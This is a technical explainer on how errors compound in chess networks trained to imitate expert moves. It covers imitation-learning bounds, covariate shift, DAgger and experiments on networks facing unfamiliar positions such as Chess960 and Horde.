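# Compounding errors in game networks trained to imitate moves

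## How move-imitation networks are trained, and how they reach unfamiliar positions

Move imitation trains a neural network to play a board game by copying an expert, which can be a person or a chess program. The network learns from a large set of positions, each paired with the move the expert made there, to output that move when it receives that position. The general method is called behavioral cloning. Engineers also use it for robots and simulated cars, because it turns the difficult problem of acting well over time into the familiar one of predicting a label.

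Move imitation works better in chess than one might expect. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of 270 million parameters to imitate the moves of Stockfish, the leading chess program. On a test set of ordinary positions, it picked Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time and one of Stockfish's top five moves 87% of the time. Every move it gave was legal, though nobody had programmed the rules into it. It chose its moves without search, that is, without first trying out future moves.

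However, all of those positions came from other players' games. Once the network plays its own games, its moves help decide which positions come next, and these may not resemble the ones it learned from.

### A game as a sequence of decisions

For one player, a game of chess is a sequence of decisions. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes an expert's demonstration as s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, where each s is a state and each a is the action the expert took in it. In chess, the state is the position and the action is the move. The opponent replies between one state and the next, so for the learner, the opponent is part of the environment. The horizon, T, is the number of decisions one player makes in a game, which is about 40 in a 40-move game.

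A policy is a rule that maps a position to a move, or to probabilities over moves. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical network policy for chess. Its input is a string of 77 symbols that records where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, which castling moves remain possible and a few counters. It outputs a probability for each of 1,968 conceivable moves, and the program plays the legal move with the highest probability.

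Other designs differ mainly in their input. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) presents Maia, a set of networks built to predict human moves, which also receive the last six moves by each player. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes Chess-GPT, which receives the moves so far as text, without a board, and predicts the next character.

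Training adjusts the network until the experts' moves become as probable as possible under its policy. The likelihood of the whole data set is the product of the probabilities that the policy π gives to each expert move. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the thing to maximize into a loss to minimize. For one position s with expert move a, the loss is

ℓ(s, a) = −log π(a | s)

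and training minimizes its average over the data. If the network gives the expert's move a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At 0.5 it is 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

The derivation treats the pairs of position and move as independent, although moves from the same game aren't. Santana argues that this simplification does little harm when each training batch mixes many games. Ruoss and colleagues likewise shuffle their positions and train on single boards. The loss therefore doesn't account for what happens after a move. It also averages over only the experts' positions, so a network can reach a very low loss and still play badly in other positions.

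The loss also doesn't distinguish between small and large mistakes, because it depends only on the probability the network gives to the expert's move. Probability given to the second-best move raises the loss exactly as much as probability given to a move that gives away the queen. Ruoss and colleagues compared a cloned network with networks that learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations, using 40 million data points for each. The cloned network was about 250 rating points weaker. They suspect this is because cloning discards information, and that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this.

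### Engines, ratings and blunders

A chess engine is a program that plays or analyzes chess. The engine Stockfish searches a huge tree of possible continuations, cuts off branches that cannot matter, and scores the positions at the ends, now with the help of a small neural network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes it as generally considered the strongest engine available, and researchers use it both to supply expert moves and to evaluate moves from other sources. Its evaluations are very good but not perfect. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) shows a drawn position that Stockfish scored as completely winning after searching 11 billion positions.

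An Elo rating measures playing strength. It rises with wins and falls with losses, and a win over a stronger opponent raises it more. Ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans. Lichess, a free chess site, supplies most of the data in this field. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote, the mean rating there was 1525, and a tenth of players were rated above 2000. Ratings from different groups of players are not directly comparable.

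Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. Win probability is easier to interpret, and Lichess has a standard formula for converting one to the other:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An even position gives 50%, a one-pawn advantage 59% and a three-pawn advantage 75%.

A blunder is a move that sharply lowers the player's win probability. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg set the threshold at 10 percentage points, using a conversion from position evaluation to win probability that they estimated from real games. Under the Lichess formula, a player in an even position crosses that threshold when their evaluation falls by a little over one pawn. A player who is six pawns ahead loses only about four percentage points by dropping a pawn. This definition therefore excludes sloppy play in games that are already decided.

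### New positions and unfamiliar ones

Nearly every chess game soon reaches positions not found in recorded games. Karvonen sampled 100 games played by Chess-GPT, and by the tenth turn each differed from every game in its training set. Ruoss and colleagues drew test games from a different month than their training games, and only 14.7% of the test boards also appeared in training, mostly from the first few moves. These networks can still play sensibly at move 15, which they could not do if they had only memorized positions.

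So an unfamiliar position is one of a kind that the process behind the training data rarely or never produces. A new middlegame position from a standard opening is still familiar. A board with three white queens is clearly unfamiliar. Mészáros and colleagues ensured this for their network by removing, from 528 million training positions, the roughly 2.5 million in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, or had two bishops on squares of the same color. In most real cases, unfamiliarity is a matter of degree.

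The mismatch is called covariate shift, meaning that the mix of positions changes while the best move in each position stays the same. The network's chance of finding that move may depend on whether a grandmaster's play or a network's mistakes led to the position.

A network can reach unfamiliar positions through its own mistakes. If it plays a move no expert would play, the game can enter positions that never arose in the experts' games, where the network is more likely to make another mistake. Supervised learning usually assumes that test examples come from the same source as training examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this assumption fails here because the learner's outputs affect its later inputs. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the game's length.

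The opponent can also lead the network into unfamiliar positions, even if the network has made no mistakes. The opponent makes half the moves, and may be much weaker than the players in the training data, prefer unusual moves, or deliberately look for weaknesses. Ruoss and colleagues slightly randomized their network's first five moves, partly to stop opponents from repeatedly winning the same game. They concede that a patient opponent might still find weaknesses in a policy that otherwise always plays the same move in a given position.

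Finally, a game can start from an unfamiliar position. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the first move, and Karvonen started some test games with 20 randomly selected moves. Researchers like such starts because they separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of being in a worse position. After a network blunders, its position is both unfamiliar and worse, so a loss from there doesn't show that its play got any worse. A Chess960 start is unfamiliar but roughly fair to both sides.

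In one game from Ruoss and colleagues, a close relative of a move-imitation network played Black. It had learned from the same human positions but predicted the win probability of each legal move. It answered 1.b3 with a well-known line of the Nimzowitsch–Larsen Attack, and after twenty moves material was level. Then its bishop captured a pawn on h3 that looked free. White pushed a pawn from g3 to g4, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened a line for White's queen to take it. Black ended up with one pawn for a bishop, a deficit of about two pawns by the usual count. In an otherwise even game, that deficit alone would lower Black's chance of winning to 32%. Strong players hardly ever give a bishop away like this, so a network that had learned only from their games would have to find forty more moves in a kind of position those games barely contain.

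Strong opponents punish even one such mistake, and the masters who reviewed the network's games blamed most of its losses to other programs on a single tactical blunder in each game. This game therefore illustrates how a network gets into such a position, but it is not evidence that more errors follow.

Which positions are unfamiliar to a network also depends on whose games it learned from. Amateurs often lose bishops. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected 182 million blunders from Lichess games played between 2017 and 2019, using only the roughly 10% of games that already had engine analysis. Positions where one player is a piece down are therefore common in training data from Lichess but rare in games between top engines.

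### Who chose the positions, and who chose the moves

Anyone building a training set for a move-imitation network chooses whose play produces the positions and who supplies the labels, which are the moves to imitate. These can be different players.

In the simplest case, move-imitation networks are trained on human games. Each Maia network learned from 12 million games by humans at one skill level, with the human's move as the label, and Chess-GPT learned from 16 million Lichess games. Maia-3, by Monroe and colleagues, is the newest system of this type and predicts the human's move 57.1% of the time. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024) describes a second training set for Chess-GPT, made up of five million engine-only games in which Stockfish at a strength of 3200 played White against versions of itself rated from 1300 to 3200.

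ChessBench, the data set that Ruoss and colleagues released, takes its positions from ten million human games on Lichess. The label for each position is the move Stockfish chose after evaluating each legal move for 50 milliseconds, not the move the human played.

Ross and colleagues introduced an algorithm called DAgger and tested it on two video games. In DAgger, the network plays, and the expert says what the network should have done in the positions it reached.

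*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, without an outside expert. Before each move, it runs a search guided by its network. The search returns a probability for each move, and the network trains to match those probabilities. The relevant part of its loss is −Σ π(a) log p(a), where π now stands for the search's probabilities and p for the network's. If the search puts all the probability on one move, this is exactly the behavioral-cloning loss. In that sense, AlphaZero's network is also a move-imitation network, with the search as its expert.

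| Training method | Whose play produced the positions | Who supplied the moves to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, Maia-3, Chess-GPT | Humans | The same humans |
| Chess-GPT's engine data | Stockfish at various strengths | The same versions of Stockfish |
| Cloning on ChessBench | Humans | Stockfish |
| DAgger | The expert at first, then the network | The expert, which in chess would be an engine |
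| AlphaZero | The network together with its search | The same search |
| Recent Leela networks | An earlier network together with its search | The earlier network's search |

AlphaZero's search picks the moves in its training games, so the network trains on positions that it and the search reach together. Without search, the network would make different mistakes and reach different positions. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. Monroe and Chalmers trained their Leela network on a fixed collection of 500 million games that an older network had already played, and their early experiments showed no loss of quality from using these games. Their network never trained on positions from its own games, although the older network had a nearly identical design.

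The positions and the move labels in a training set can be changed separately. ChessBench replaces the human's move with Stockfish's, which improves the labels but adds no positions. If the human games never contain some kind of position, the network still learns nothing about it, however good the labels are. DAgger changes the positions and can keep the same expert labeling them throughout.

Many natural comparisons change the training positions and the labels at the same time. Monroe and colleagues used one architecture for Maia-3 and for new Leela networks, but Maia-3 learned human moves in positions from human games, while the Leela networks learned search results in self-play positions. If a Leela network were steadier in unfamiliar positions, either the training positions or the labels could explain it. Separating the two effects would take a third network, trained on the self-play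 positions with labels from another source, or on the human positions with labels from Leela's search.

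## How errors grow over the length of a game

A network that chooses the wrong move 1% of the time makes an average of 0.4 mistakes in a 40-move game. This assumes that the error rate stays at 1% after a mistake, which may not hold under covariate shift. Imitation learning theory gives upper bounds on how much the errors can compound, and these bounds depend heavily on how the game is scored and whether the network could have matched its expert.

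### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the best-known upper bound on this growth. Suppose a game lasts T moves, each move receives a penalty between 0 and 1, and the expert always plays the same move in a given position. If the network disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the positions that arise when the expert plays, the network's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

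To see why, imagine the network and the expert playing the same game side by side, against the same opponent. Until the network first deviates, both have the same position on the board. It comes from the expert's own play, so the error rate on the expert's positions still applies. If that rate is ε_t at move t, the chance that the first deviation comes at move t is at most ε_t. After the deviation, a low error rate on the expert's positions guarantees nothing, so the proof assumes the highest possible cost, 1, for that move and every later one. That makes T − t + 1 moves, and

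extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ ε_t = T²ε

The last step holds because the T error rates average ε, so they add up to Tε. One factor of T is the number of moves at which the first mistake can happen, and the other is the number of moves it can affect. If the error rate is the same at every move, the middle expression is about half of T²ε.

No general bound can grow more slowly than this. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024), a set of Harvard lecture slides, gives an example with three states. From the starting state, the right action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, and the wrong action leads to a state that gives no reward. The learner takes the wrong action at the start with probability Tε and acts perfectly in the rewarding state. Its error rate averaged over the T steps of a demonstration is therefore ε. In the state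 with no reward, it always chooses wrongly and stays there, but its training error doesn't reflect this because no demonstration contains that state. The loss is εT(T − 1). With ε = 1% and T = 40, that is 15.6 out of a possible 39.

Ross and colleagues mention a second example, due to Kääriäinen, in which a network predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. A simple version alternates between 0 and 1, and the network has to output the opposite of the previous symbol. In training it receives the correct previous symbol and errs with probability ε. In use it receives its own last output. One error puts it out of step, and every later output is wrong until another error happens to put it back. Output number t is therefore wrong whenever the number of errors so far is odd, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. Adding this up over T outputs gives the expected number of mistakes:

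T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

With ε = 1% and T = 40, the formula gives about 6.4 mistakes, compared with 0.4 if the network always received the correct previous symbol.

This example differs from chess in how mistakes are counted. The network applies its rule wrongly only 1% of the time throughout, but its mistakes multiply because the scoring compares each output with a fixed sequence. A chess engine evaluates each move in the position on the board, so a network that blunders once and then plays well has made one mistake. Mistakes multiply in chess only if the error rate rises during the game.

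*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) contrasts discrete problems, where the penalty for plain cloning grows at most quadratically with the number of steps, with continuous control, such as robotics, where errors can grow exponentially. A robot's movement never matches the expert's exactly, and the physics can magnify a tiny difference at every step. A chess move can match exactly, so results about exponential error growth in robotics don't carry over directly to chess.

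### What each move costs

The T²ε bound assumes the worst after the first mistake. There is also an exact expression for the loss, which Ross and colleagues obtain by letting the expert take over partway through the game. Let J_t be the average total cost when the network plays the first t moves and the expert plays the rest. J_0 is then the expert's cost and J_T is the network's. The difference between them is the sum of the steps J_t − J_(t−1), and each step compares two games that differ only in who plays move t. In both, the network plays everything before that move and the expert plays everything after it. So

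J_T − J_0 = Σ E[ Q(s_t, network's move) − Q(s_t, expert's move) ]

where s_t is the position that the network's own play has reached at move t, and Q(s, a) is the expected cost of playing a in s and then letting the expert continue. The loss is exactly the sum of what the network's moves cost, each priced as if the expert played on.

When a chess engine annotates a finished game, it compares the evaluation before and after each move, and the drops for one player add up to roughly this sum. The two differ because Q is based on continued play against the actual opponent, while an engine's evaluation is based on strong play by both sides.

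Recoverability, written u, is the largest loss, in this sense, that any single wrong move can cause. If the network errs at rate ε′ on its own positions, the identity bounds the total loss by uTε′. When the expert can recover within a few moves, u stays small however long the game is. When one mistake ruins the rest of the game, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. DAgger relies on this result by training on the network's own positions, which reduces ε′, whereas ordinary cloning reduces only ε.

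Janson proves the quadratic bound using the identity with the roles of expert and network swapped. This version sums losses over the expert's positions and measures the loss from each mistake as if the network played the rest of the game. The network makes Tε mistakes on average in the expert's positions, and each adds at most T to the total loss, which gives T²ε. Ordinary cloning limits the number of these mistakes but not the loss from each one, because that loss includes the effects of the network's later mistakes in positions it never trained on.

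### Games scored only by their result

A chess player scores only at the end of the game, with 1 point for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, so even the worst mistake on move 3 loses at most one point. If the network never deviates from the expert in a game, it scores what the expert would have scored. Its average score is therefore below the expert's by at most the probability that it ever deviates during a game, which is at most Tε.

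*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes this argument for any game whose total payoff lies between 0 and R. The loss is then at most R times the chance of ever deviating. If every move can earn a point, R equals T and the bound is again T²ε, but if only the result counts, R is 1 and the bound is linear in T. The paper also shows that one can measure the chance of deviating without letting the network play, by comparing its choice with the expert's at each move of the expert's games. The share of these games with at least one disagreement equals the share of the network's own games in which it would deviate, as long as the opponents behave the same way.

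The linear bound holds no matter how badly the network plays after its first deviation. A rising error rate can therefore worsen the result only if the first mistake has not already decided the game.

In a made-up example, a network plays 40 moves per game, blundering on 1% of moves until its first blunder and on 5% after that. The chance of a game without blunders is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, regardless of the later rate. In the other 33% of games, an average of about 21 moves remain after the first blunder, so the average across all games is about 6.9 moves at the higher rate. The expected number of blunders per game is therefore 0.33 + 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.68.

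| | Blunder rate stays at 1% | Blunder rate rises to 5% after the first blunder |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a game without blunders | 67% | 67% |
| Expected blunders per game | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Chance of two or more blunders | 6% | 20% |

Against an opponent who wins after any blunder, the network loses a third of its games in both columns, so the higher error rate does no harm. Against an opponent who usually fails to punish the first blunder and wins only after a second, it loses 6% of its games in one column and 20% in the other. Compounding does the most harm when good play could still have repaired the first mistake.

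The move-by-move identity leads to the same conclusion. If a blunder loses at most 0.2 points when the expert plays the rest of the game, the total loss is at most 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 points per game at the constant rate and 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.14 at the rising rate. If a blunder can lose the full point, the identity limits the loss only to 0.68, which is useless because the chance of ever blundering already limits it to 0.33.

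How well a player can recover from an error depends on the opponent. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, which predicts the value of each move, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. One explanation they suggest is that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also note that humans resign lost positions where programs play on, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. They didn't test these explanations. The first fits the masters' finding that most of the network's losses to programs came from a single blunder, which left little for later errors to change.

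### Why disagreement with an engine is a poor measure of error

All of these bounds depend on ε, and for chess they are meaningless if ε is set to the obvious measure, the share of positions in which the network and the engine choose different moves. A small network with 9 million parameters, which Ruoss and colleagues trained to imitate Stockfish, matched the engine's move in 56.7% of test positions. With ε at 43%, the linear bound on the loss over 40 moves is 17 points, but a game is worth only one point. If disagreements were independent, the network would match Stockfish on all 40 moves in about one game in seven billion.

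Most of these disagreements do little or no harm. Many positions have several good moves, sometimes with exactly the same value. When Stockfish rated several moves as equally best, Ruoss and colleagues picked one arbitrarily as the label, so even a perfect player would often choose a different one.

Networks with similar agreement rates can also differ in strength. Another 9-million-parameter network from the same experiments, trained to predict the value of positions, agreed with Stockfish 58.5% of the time, barely more than the cloned network. But it solved 77.5% of chess puzzles, compared with 65.7% for the cloned network. A puzzle counts as solved only if the network finds the entire winning sequence. The two networks differed most in positions where a wrong move does the most damage, and the agreement rate counts those positions the same as any others.

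A better ε would count only moves that hurt the player's chances, such as blunders. This brings the numbers down to a sensible size, but it breaks a step in the proof. The proof requires the network and the expert to have the same position until the first error, and even a harmless disagreement gives them different positions. After that, the network may be in positions that the expert would never have reached, so its blunder rate on the expert's positions no longer applies. The 1% in the worked example must therefore be the blunder rate in positions that the network itself reaches without blundering, which can only be measured by letting it play. The move-by-move identity avoids this problem because it uses the network's own positions, and a harmless move adds nothing to the sum.

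### When the network can represent the expert

The quadratic bound takes ε as given. Foster and colleagues instead asked how well cloning does with a given number of expert games, and their answer was much more optimistic. They studied training with the logarithmic loss, which move-imitation networks normally use.

Their argument starts from the probability of a complete game, which is the product of the network's probabilities for its own moves and the opponent's probabilities for the replies. The replies don't depend on which network is in training. So the network with the lowest total log loss is also the one that makes the complete expert games most probable. Statisticians have long known how fast such an estimate improves. If the network comes from a set of N candidates that includes the expert, and the data contain n games, then with probability at least 1 − δ

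D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

where D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the complete games that the network plays with those that the expert plays. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the network's average loss is at most D.

The length of the game doesn't appear in the formula. With a billion candidates, 10,000 expert games and δ = 1%, the loss is at most about 0.07 points per game, whether games last 40 moves or 400. (Real networks have continuous weights and so infinitely many candidates, but similar results hold with another measure of size in place of N.)

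The bound is independent of game length under two conditions. The set of candidates must contain the expert, which theorists call realizability, and the same parameters must serve for every move. With a separate network for each move number, the number of candidates N would be a product of T factors, so log N would grow in proportion to T and the bound would depend on game length. When one network plays all the moves, longer games give it more chances to go wrong but also more examples to learn from, and the two effects cancel.

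None of this contradicts the T²ε bound. In Janson's example, the learner errs at the first step with probability Tε. Every demonstration shows the right action at that step, so training with the log loss on n demonstrations would reduce this probability to roughly 1/n. The learner would then lose about T/n in reward, which is linear in T because the example gives a reward at every step.

### Copying a search engine in one pass

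Move-imitation networks meet the second condition, since one network chooses every move. It is much less clear that they meet the first, because Stockfish produces its labels by searching and can search deeper in positions that need it, while a network does the same amount of computation for every position.

In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, networks that predicted move values reached Elo ratings of 2025 with 9 million parameters, 2259 with 136 million and 2299 with 270 million. The version of Stockfish that had labeled their data reached 2711. The last doubling in size added 40 points, and the researchers describe perfect distillation as "still beyond reach". They leave open whether larger networks would close the gap.

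Some of the difference would remain for any network with the same input. Stockfish tracks which positions have already occurred, but Ruoss and colleagues' network receives only the current board. A game is drawn when the same position occurs three times, so the right move can depend on this history. A related problem arises in completely winning positions, where many moves share the top value. The network sometimes switches between winning plans without carrying any of them out, and eventually draws or even loses. By the move-by-move identity, this switching adds no loss until the one move that gives up the win. They got around the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

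A gap between network and engine can have several causes. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes optimization error, where training fails to find the best available network, from finite-sample error, where there are too few demonstrations. The remaining error is misspecification, which neither more data nor a better training method can remove because no network of the chosen kind plays like the expert. In the chess case, the missing move history guarantees some misspecification. The fixed amount of computation probably adds more, but nobody has measured how much of the 400-point gap comes from each cause.

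Foster and colleagues also assume that the expert played the games in the training data. ChessBench doesn't meet this assumption either, because its positions come from human games and only the labels come from Stockfish. Foster and colleagues' guarantee therefore doesn't cover the best-studied case of a chess network that copies an engine.

### What happens when the network cannot match its expert

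In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) sort imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the expert and whether the expert's demonstrations cover the situations the learner will reach. They measure coverage by a number C, where no situation may be more than C times as common in the learner's play as in the demonstrations.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Do the demonstrations cover the learner's situations? | Extra cost of cloning |
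|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Approaches zero with enough data |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, with a finite C | At most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | No | Up to T²ε |

The middle bound combines two earlier ideas. If no position is more than C times as common in the network's games as in the data, the network's error rate in those games is at most Cε, and recoverability limits the damage from each error. Suppose positions where the player to move is a piece down make up 2% of the training data but 20% of the positions in the network's own games. Then C is at least 10, and a network with a 1% error rate on the training positions could average up to 10% in its own games.

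In the hard regime, the learner can reach situations that the demonstrations contain no information about. Spencer and colleagues conclude that quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case, unless the learner can ask the expert what to do in those situations.

By this classification, the source of the training positions should matter a great deal in chess. A network trained on Lichess games, where players often lose pieces, is probably in the middle regime, while one trained only on games between top engines is much closer to the hard regime.

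A low average error rate can also hide where a limited learner makes its errors. Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car that learns to predict braking from whether it was braking a moment ago. The prediction is nearly always right, because drivers usually keep doing what they were doing. It is wrong when a driver would start or stop braking, and once the car brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. They also found that plain cloning did excellently on the benchmarks commonly used to test imitation methods, because those benchmarks belonged to the easy regime, so good results on them are weak evidence that cloning will work elsewhere.

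*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* by Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyzes cloning with the log loss when no candidate matches the expert. The trained network's squared distance D² can then be larger than the best candidate's by a factor proportional to T, the length of the game. The resulting limit on the lost payoff grows with the square root of that factor, so it doubles when games become four times as long. The paper lists training a weaker student on a powerful teacher among the likely sources of such a mismatch, and a network that copies a search engine is an example of this.

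Part of the trouble is that the log loss has no upper limit. If a candidate plays almost exactly like the expert but gives zero probability to one rare expert move, its loss becomes infinite as soon as that move appears in the data, and training will select a candidate that is mediocre everywhere instead. Rohatgi and colleagues show that mixing some of the expert's own probabilities into the loss fixes this problem, but the factor of T remains. They prove that it remains for every method that adds up a separate loss for each move, including some methods that collect data from the learner's own play.

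One known estimator avoids the factor by comparing candidates on complete games, but it is far too slow for training networks. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no fast algorithm can come close to matching it, even for a simple class of models. The impossibility proof for move-by-move losses is limited because it uses an example in which the mismatch between the expert and the best candidate is exponentially small. It shows that no general guarantee can do better, but it does not show that chess networks actually incur a penalty of this size.

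The most direct experiment comes from robotics. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts to control simulated walking bodies with full knowledge of the body's state. They then trained students that received only the last three observations, and varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps. After adjusting for the students' average error in predicting actions, they found that the cloned students' loss grew strongly with the horizon. It grew less for students trained with DAgger, which they attribute to recoverability. Foster and colleagues had found little effect of the horizon in similar tasks, but their imitators had the same architecture as their experts. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification, more than a shortage of data, may be the main reason cloning gets worse over long horizons.

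Their students lacked information, while a chess network mostly lacks calculation, and their theory suggests that this difference matters. They analyze a sensor that gives an unreliable reading with a small probability δ at each step of an episode of T steps. If the world is deterministic, earlier readings make up for a bad one, and a student that remembers everything loses only an amount proportional to δ over the whole episode. If the world is random enough, earlier readings don't help, and even the best student's chance of departing from the expert's behavior grows in proportion to δT. Chess seems closer to the second case, even though its rules are deterministic, because each new position can require a calculation that solving the previous one doesn't provide.

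A student that can't match its expert also has to choose which mistakes to make, and it can't learn this from imitation alone. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that it has to act in the environment to find out which of its unavoidable errors do serious harm. They compare the problem to a tightrope that an expert can cross safely but a clumsier student should avoid by taking another route. In chess, the engine's top choice may be a sacrifice that works only if the player finds five exact moves afterwards. A network that can copy the sacrifice but not the follow-up would do better to play the engine's second choice, yet the cloning loss penalizes it for doing so.

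## What chess networks that see only the board do in unfamiliar positions

The theory puts an upper limit on the harm errors can do, but it can't predict how often a chess network will err in positions unlike its training data. The most direct test comes from Mészáros and colleagues, whose network imitates Stockfish and sees only the current board. They excluded positions that only a pawn promotion can produce from its training data, so they could test it on a kind of position it had never seen.

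### Legal moves and good moves

For each test board, the researchers took the network's most likely move, without filtering out illegal moves. They then checked whether the move was legal and whether it matched the first choice of Stockfish 17, a newer version than the one that supplied the training labels.

| Boards | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
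| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles (extra pieces, or two bishops on one color) | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Positions from games with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Knights-and-rooks boards | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The boards in the last row are artificial. White has a king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights, and Black has only a king.

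The network made only four illegal moves on the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, all with pinned pieces, which may not move because they shield their own king from attack. Since 342 of the puzzles contained a pinned piece, it made legal moves in almost 99% of those. One of the four illegal moves was by a queen, and would have given checkmate if it hadn't exposed the network's own king.

General-purpose language models do worse. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), their moves were legal much less often, and were much weaker, as positions became less familiar. A specialized network can also fail if its training set is poor. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a small network on 13.3 million puzzle positions, and it gave legal moves on 98.5% of new checkmate puzzles. When the same design was trained on positions from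 1,050 engine games, the figure was only 28.3%. Tang attributes the difference to the kind of positions in the data. But the second training set had only 54,681 positions, and the network was trained on each one thousands of times, so memorization could explain the result just as well.

A network can learn the rules of chess without learning to choose good moves, and vice versa. Ruoss and colleagues found that a network trained to predict the values of moves ranked a legal move first on only 0.5% of ordinary boards. It had never trained on illegal moves, so the values it gave them were arbitrary. Yet networks of this kind play very strong chess once a program removes the illegal moves. A high rate of legal moves in unfamiliar positions is therefore good evidence that a network has learned how the pieces move, but weak evidence of how well it will play.

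### What agreement with Stockfish can show

The puzzles give the cleanest comparison, because each has only one good move. Stockfish found the first move of the solution in 99.2% of the unfamiliar puzzles, so when the network disagrees with it there, the network is almost always wrong. The network agreed with Stockfish 2.8 percentage points less often on unfamiliar puzzles than on familiar ones, a difference that chance alone could produce with 1,000 puzzles in each set. It fully solved 58.8% of the familiar puzzles and 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones, a difference that is also close to the margin of error.

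However, only the extra queen makes these puzzles unfamiliar. It moves like any other queen, and the usual tactics win the game.

In ordinary positions, several moves are often about equally good. Mészáros and colleagues compared Stockfish 17's moves with the older version's labels on 100 ordinary boards, and the two versions agreed on 63. The network's 56% is therefore not far below what a strong engine would score.

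The problem is worst at the start of a game. In a Chess960 starting position, a player has at most 20 legal moves, or about 12 excluding single-square pawn moves, which strong players rarely choose. The network's move was Stockfish's first choice only 22.7% of the time, but among its top ten 88.8% of the time. Neither figure means much by itself, because many of the moves are reasonable and picking at random from the 12 usual ones would land in the top ten about 83% of the time.

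Across the 959 starting positions, the network opened with d4 or c4 72% of the time, while Stockfish did so 28% of the time and moved the other pawns much more often. The network was apparently falling back on openings from standard chess. But it did take some account of how the pieces were arranged, because it matched Stockfish more often than the 12% or so expected if it had played the same mix of first moves regardless of the arrangement.

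The low agreement in positions with extra pieces is harder to interpret. Mészáros and colleagues argue that good moves are scarce late in a game, which should make it easier to agree with Stockfish. On that view, 30.5% agreement is a bad result. But a player with three queens usually has many ways to win, so most of the disagreements may do no harm. These positions also come from later in the game than the ordinary ones, so the two groups differ in more than familiarity. The paper doesn't report how much win probability each of the network's moves gives up, which would settle the matter.

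On the knights-and-rooks boards, the network does seem to pick moves at random. White has roughly 60 or 70 legal moves on a typical board, so a random choice would match Stockfish's move between 1% and 2% of the time and fall in its top ten about 15% of the time. The network's figures are 2.0% and 13.8%. Even here, most moves keep the win because White is so far ahead.

### Whole games in Chess960 and Horde

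Mészáros and colleagues also entered their network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 100 games for each pair of players. It came third of six in standard chess, with 61% of the available points, and fifth in Chess960, with 36%. Its rating relative to those five opponents was about 240 points lower in Chess960 than in standard chess.

The Chess960 result is the best available evidence that a cloned chess network plays worse in unfamiliar positions even when those positions are no less favorable to it. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in each game, so the network took over in positions that were presumably close to even. Poor opening moves by the network can't explain the result either, because Stockfish played the opening.

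The result doesn't show whether errors compound within a game, because the same final score is possible whether the network's error rate rises, falls or stays steady. The rate might even fall, since Chess960 positions tend to look more like ordinary ones as pieces develop and are captured.

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network came last, with 15% of the points. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. Horde changes the goal of the game as well as the positions, so it tests more than how well the network copes with covariate shift. Even a perfect chess player would need to learn the new goal to choose good moves as Black. The network's wins are rather surprising, and Mészáros and colleagues suggest that its habit of capturing pieces helped.

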